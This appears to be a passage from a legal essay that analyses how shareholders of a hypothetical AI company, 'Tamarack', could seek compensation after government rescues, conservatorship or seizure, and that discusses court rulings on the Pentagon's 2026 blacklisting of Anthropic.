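Now suppose Tamarack has spent its cash on data centers and its lenders refuse to lend more. The government lends it enough to survive and, as at AIG, demands 79.9 percent of the company in new stock. Tamarack issues about 3.98 billion shares to the government, bringing the total to about 4.98 billion. If the rescued company is worth $60 billion, the old shareholders' 20.1 percent is worth $12.06 billion, or $12.06 a share.

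Tamarack's shares were once worth $100, but that price is no longer relevant because the company ran out of cash before the government acted. The shareholders' loss depends on what would have happened without the takeover.

| Without the government's deal | Old holders would have had | Illustrative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, with nothing left for shareholders | $0 | None |
| A private rescue | $20 billion | $7.94 billion |
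| The same government loan, but no stock for the government | $60 billion | $47.94 billion |

Under the car dealers' case, owners claiming a regulatory taking must compare their position with what it would have been without government aid, which rules out the last row. They could still try that row's comparison in a claim for illegal exaction, since the Federal Circuit vacated Wheeler's award of zero damages without deciding whether he had used the right comparison.

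Shareholders would need solid evidence that a private rescue was available. Suppose a group of investors had signed an offer to provide the same cash for two-thirds of the company. If Tamarack would again have been worth $60 billion, the old shareholders' third would have been worth $20 billion. The shareholders would then have to explain why the directors accepted the government's worse terms. If the directors simply chose badly, the shareholders' complaint is against them. If officials told the investors to withdraw, the shareholders would have good evidence of both coercion and value, which the Chrysler dealers struggled to prove together.

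If bankruptcy was the only alternative to a private rescue, the chance of a rescue would have to be above 60 percent before the government's deal left the old shareholders worse off. At an even chance, investors would have valued the old shares at about $10 billion, which is less than the $12.06 billion the holders kept.

Under the AIG ruling, the claim would probably belong to Tamarack, and the government would own 79.9 percent of whatever Tamarack recovered. Making up the old holders' loss of $7.94 billion would therefore take a payment to Tamarack of about $39.5 billion, and a judge seems very unlikely to order that much.

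### Control first, profits later

Congress might instead pass a conservatorship law for AI companies, and an agency might use it to take control of Tamarack while the company is healthy. The owners keep their shares but lose their votes. Over the next four years the share price falls from $100 to $30, as investors begin to doubt that they will ever receive a dividend. Then the agency orders Tamarack to pay all its profits to the Treasury, and the total value of the company's shares falls from $30 billion to $18 billion that day.

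The owners could sue the agency and Tamarack in a federal district court for breach of the implied covenant. If the court measured damages by that day's fall in the shares' value, as in the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac contract case, they could claim $12 billion. A jury could award less, and the owners would probably get nothing if the new law expressly allowed the sweep.

The owners could also claim a taking, and might value it at the same $12 billion, the market value of what they lost that day. But that claim is much less likely to succeed than the contract claim, because *Fairholme* (2022) rejected both the shareholders' takings claims and the companies'. Careful owners would bring both claims and file the takings suit first, but they could not collect the $12 billion twice.

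If a court let Tamarack itself claim a taking, the award might be much larger. At $6 billion a year, the Treasury would collect $60 billion of profits in ten years. But unless the court also stopped the sweep, Tamarack might have to hand any award back to the Treasury.

The contract claim does not cover the $70 billion that the shares lost before the sweep. To recover that loss, the owners would have to show that the agency's takeover was itself a taking. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders failed to show this, and the owners would have two years left of the six allowed for bringing the claim.

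If the agency had announced the sweep on its first day in control, and the shares had dropped from $100 to $18, the owners could have pointed to a fall of $82 billion. The agency would have argued that the change of control caused part of the fall. By waiting, the agency reduces the contract claim to $12 billion, which is two years of Tamarack's profits. Tamarack would probably pay the damages out of money that would otherwise go to the Treasury, so the government would bear the cost. It would still come out ahead from the third year.

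### Blacklisting the company, then seizing it

In the last takeover, the government declares a healthy Tamarack a security risk and forbids federal agencies and defense contractors to deal with it. Other customers leave too, and the share price falls from $100 to $40. Six months later the government seizes every share and offers $40 billion, the company's market value that day. The owners want $100 billion. Each owner clearly has a takings claim, so the dispute is over whether the blacklisting should reduce the award.

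Courts ignore a government project's effect on the price of the property it needs. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1943). In August 1937 Congress gave final approval to a reclamation project in California that included moving a railroad, and one probable route crossed the land in dispute. By the time the government sued for the land in December 1938, a settlement called Boomtown had grown up there, with homes and businesses. The Court held that the owners could not claim any increase in value since August 1937 that came from the likelihood of the government taking their land. Buyers who paid more for that reason were only guessing how much the government would have to pay.

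*Miller* was about a rise in price, but the Supreme Court's 1961 rule covers a fall as well. Tamarack's owners would get $100 a share whether news of a generous government buyout lifted the price to $130 or news of the coming seizure cut it to $70. So if the blacklisting was a step in a plan to seize Tamarack, the award should be $100 billion.

*Miller* also suggests how the government might avoid paying the other $60 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court treated land that was probably part of the project from the start differently from neighboring land that the government decided to take later. If a new railroad makes a nearby shop more valuable, and the government later decides that it needs the shop too, it must pay the higher price. Government lawyers would apply the same reasoning to a loss, arguing that owners who keep the gains from the government's other decisions should also bear the losses.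 They would say that if officials blacklisted Tamarack for security reasons, and only later thought of seizing it, the blacklisting was a separate act and the shares were really worth $40.

That is partly fair, but officials have different incentives in the two situations. They have no reason to build a railroad just to pay more for a shop, but they have an obvious reason to blacklist a company before buying it, because that lowers the price. Courts should therefore look hard at the reasons for a blacklisting that comes shortly before a seizure. The owners might find those reasons difficult to prove. In *Miller*, the date of the government's commitment was public because Congress had passed a law, but a decision to seize an AI company might appear only in classified memos.

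Even if a judge ignored the blacklisting, the award might be a little under $100 billion. Ranchers in Arizona owned 1,280 acres and used revocable permits to graze their animals on federal land, according to PastPaperHero's student case brief, *United States v. Fuller, 409 U.S. 488 (1973)*. The government condemned 920 of their acres, and the ranchers said the permits made those acres more valuable. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for value that came from its own permits. If $10 billion of Tamarack's original value came from federal contracts that agencies could cancel at any time, the government could cite the case to argue for an award of $90 billion. The owners would reply that a contract to sell software is not a permit to use public land.

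### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The government has already blacklisted a real AI company, though it has not seized it. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree on February 24, 2026. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defense, to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

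On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to their military work.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled them unlawful, because officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the statute before her did not allow Hegseth to cut off contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Her ruling leaves the government free to end its own contracts with the company by lawful means.

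In the other case, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on September 25 to uphold a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach," as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

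On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, one court has found the broad ban unlawful, and another has upheld the Pentagon's power to exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain.

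If the government seized Anthropic, the owners could cite the February meeting as evidence that the blacklisting was part of the same plan, since Hegseth threatened both blacklisting and compulsion to get the same concession. But he presented them as alternatives, and forcing a company to provide a service is different from acquiring it. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with it after the designation. Those are signs of retaliation rather than a planned takeover, so a court would probably treat the blacklisting as separate from the seizure.

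The owners could then argue that an unlawful act should not lower the price the government pays, even if the act was separate from the takeover. *Miller* does not settle this, because nobody in that case claimed the railroad was unlawful. The argument is appealing for the measures that Lin struck down, since the government would otherwise profit from its own wrong. The argument would not help the owners with the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, unless the full court or the Supreme Court reverses that ruling.

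The cost of the blacklisting would also be hard to work out. Tamarack lost 60 percent of its value, but Anthropic's value went up. Anthropic told Lin that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the designation. Yet on March 5 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

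The government argued that Anthropic's rising valuation was a reason not to grant a permanent order against the measures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that the company had been doing well because the March order had restored the earlier situation. That is persuasive, but owners seeking compensation would still have to estimate how much more Anthropic would have been worth without the blacklisting. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus also warned that government actions could cost it revenue and harm its reputation. Investors had probably allowed for some of that risk in the share price.

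A quick court order may protect owners better than a later argument about *Miller*. Anthropic got one 17 days after it sued. If Tamarack got an order as quickly, and its shares recovered to $90 before the government seized them, the two sides would be arguing over $10 billion instead of $60 billion.

### When the blacklisting makes a rescue necessary

A blacklisting could also push a company into needing a government loan. Suppose Tamarack's customers leave because of the blacklisting, its cash runs out, and the government rescues it in return for 79.9 percent of the company. If Tamarack is again worth $60 billion after the rescue, the old shareholders' stake is again worth $12.06 billion.

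The government would say that without its loan the old holders would have had nothing, so they lost nothing. The holders would say that without the blacklisting Tamarack would not have needed a loan and would still be worth $100 billion, so they lost $87.94 billion. A judge might decide that the company was already in some trouble and would have been worth, say, $50 billion without the blacklisting, which would make the loss $37.94 billion. The holders would therefore want records of how much cash Tamarack had the day before the blacklisting, and evidence that lenders were still willing to deal with it.

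The court in the car dealers' case did not decide which comparison is right. The owners' best argument is that the blacklisting and the rescue were parts of one plan, so under *Miller* a court should disregard the effects of both. Without evidence of a plan, they would have to argue that the blacklisting was unlawful.

If that argument also failed, they might never recover the loss. A district court could lift the blacklisting but could not make the government pay for the customers who had already left. The claim over the rescue would probably belong to Tamarack, and by then the government could elect Tamarack's directors.
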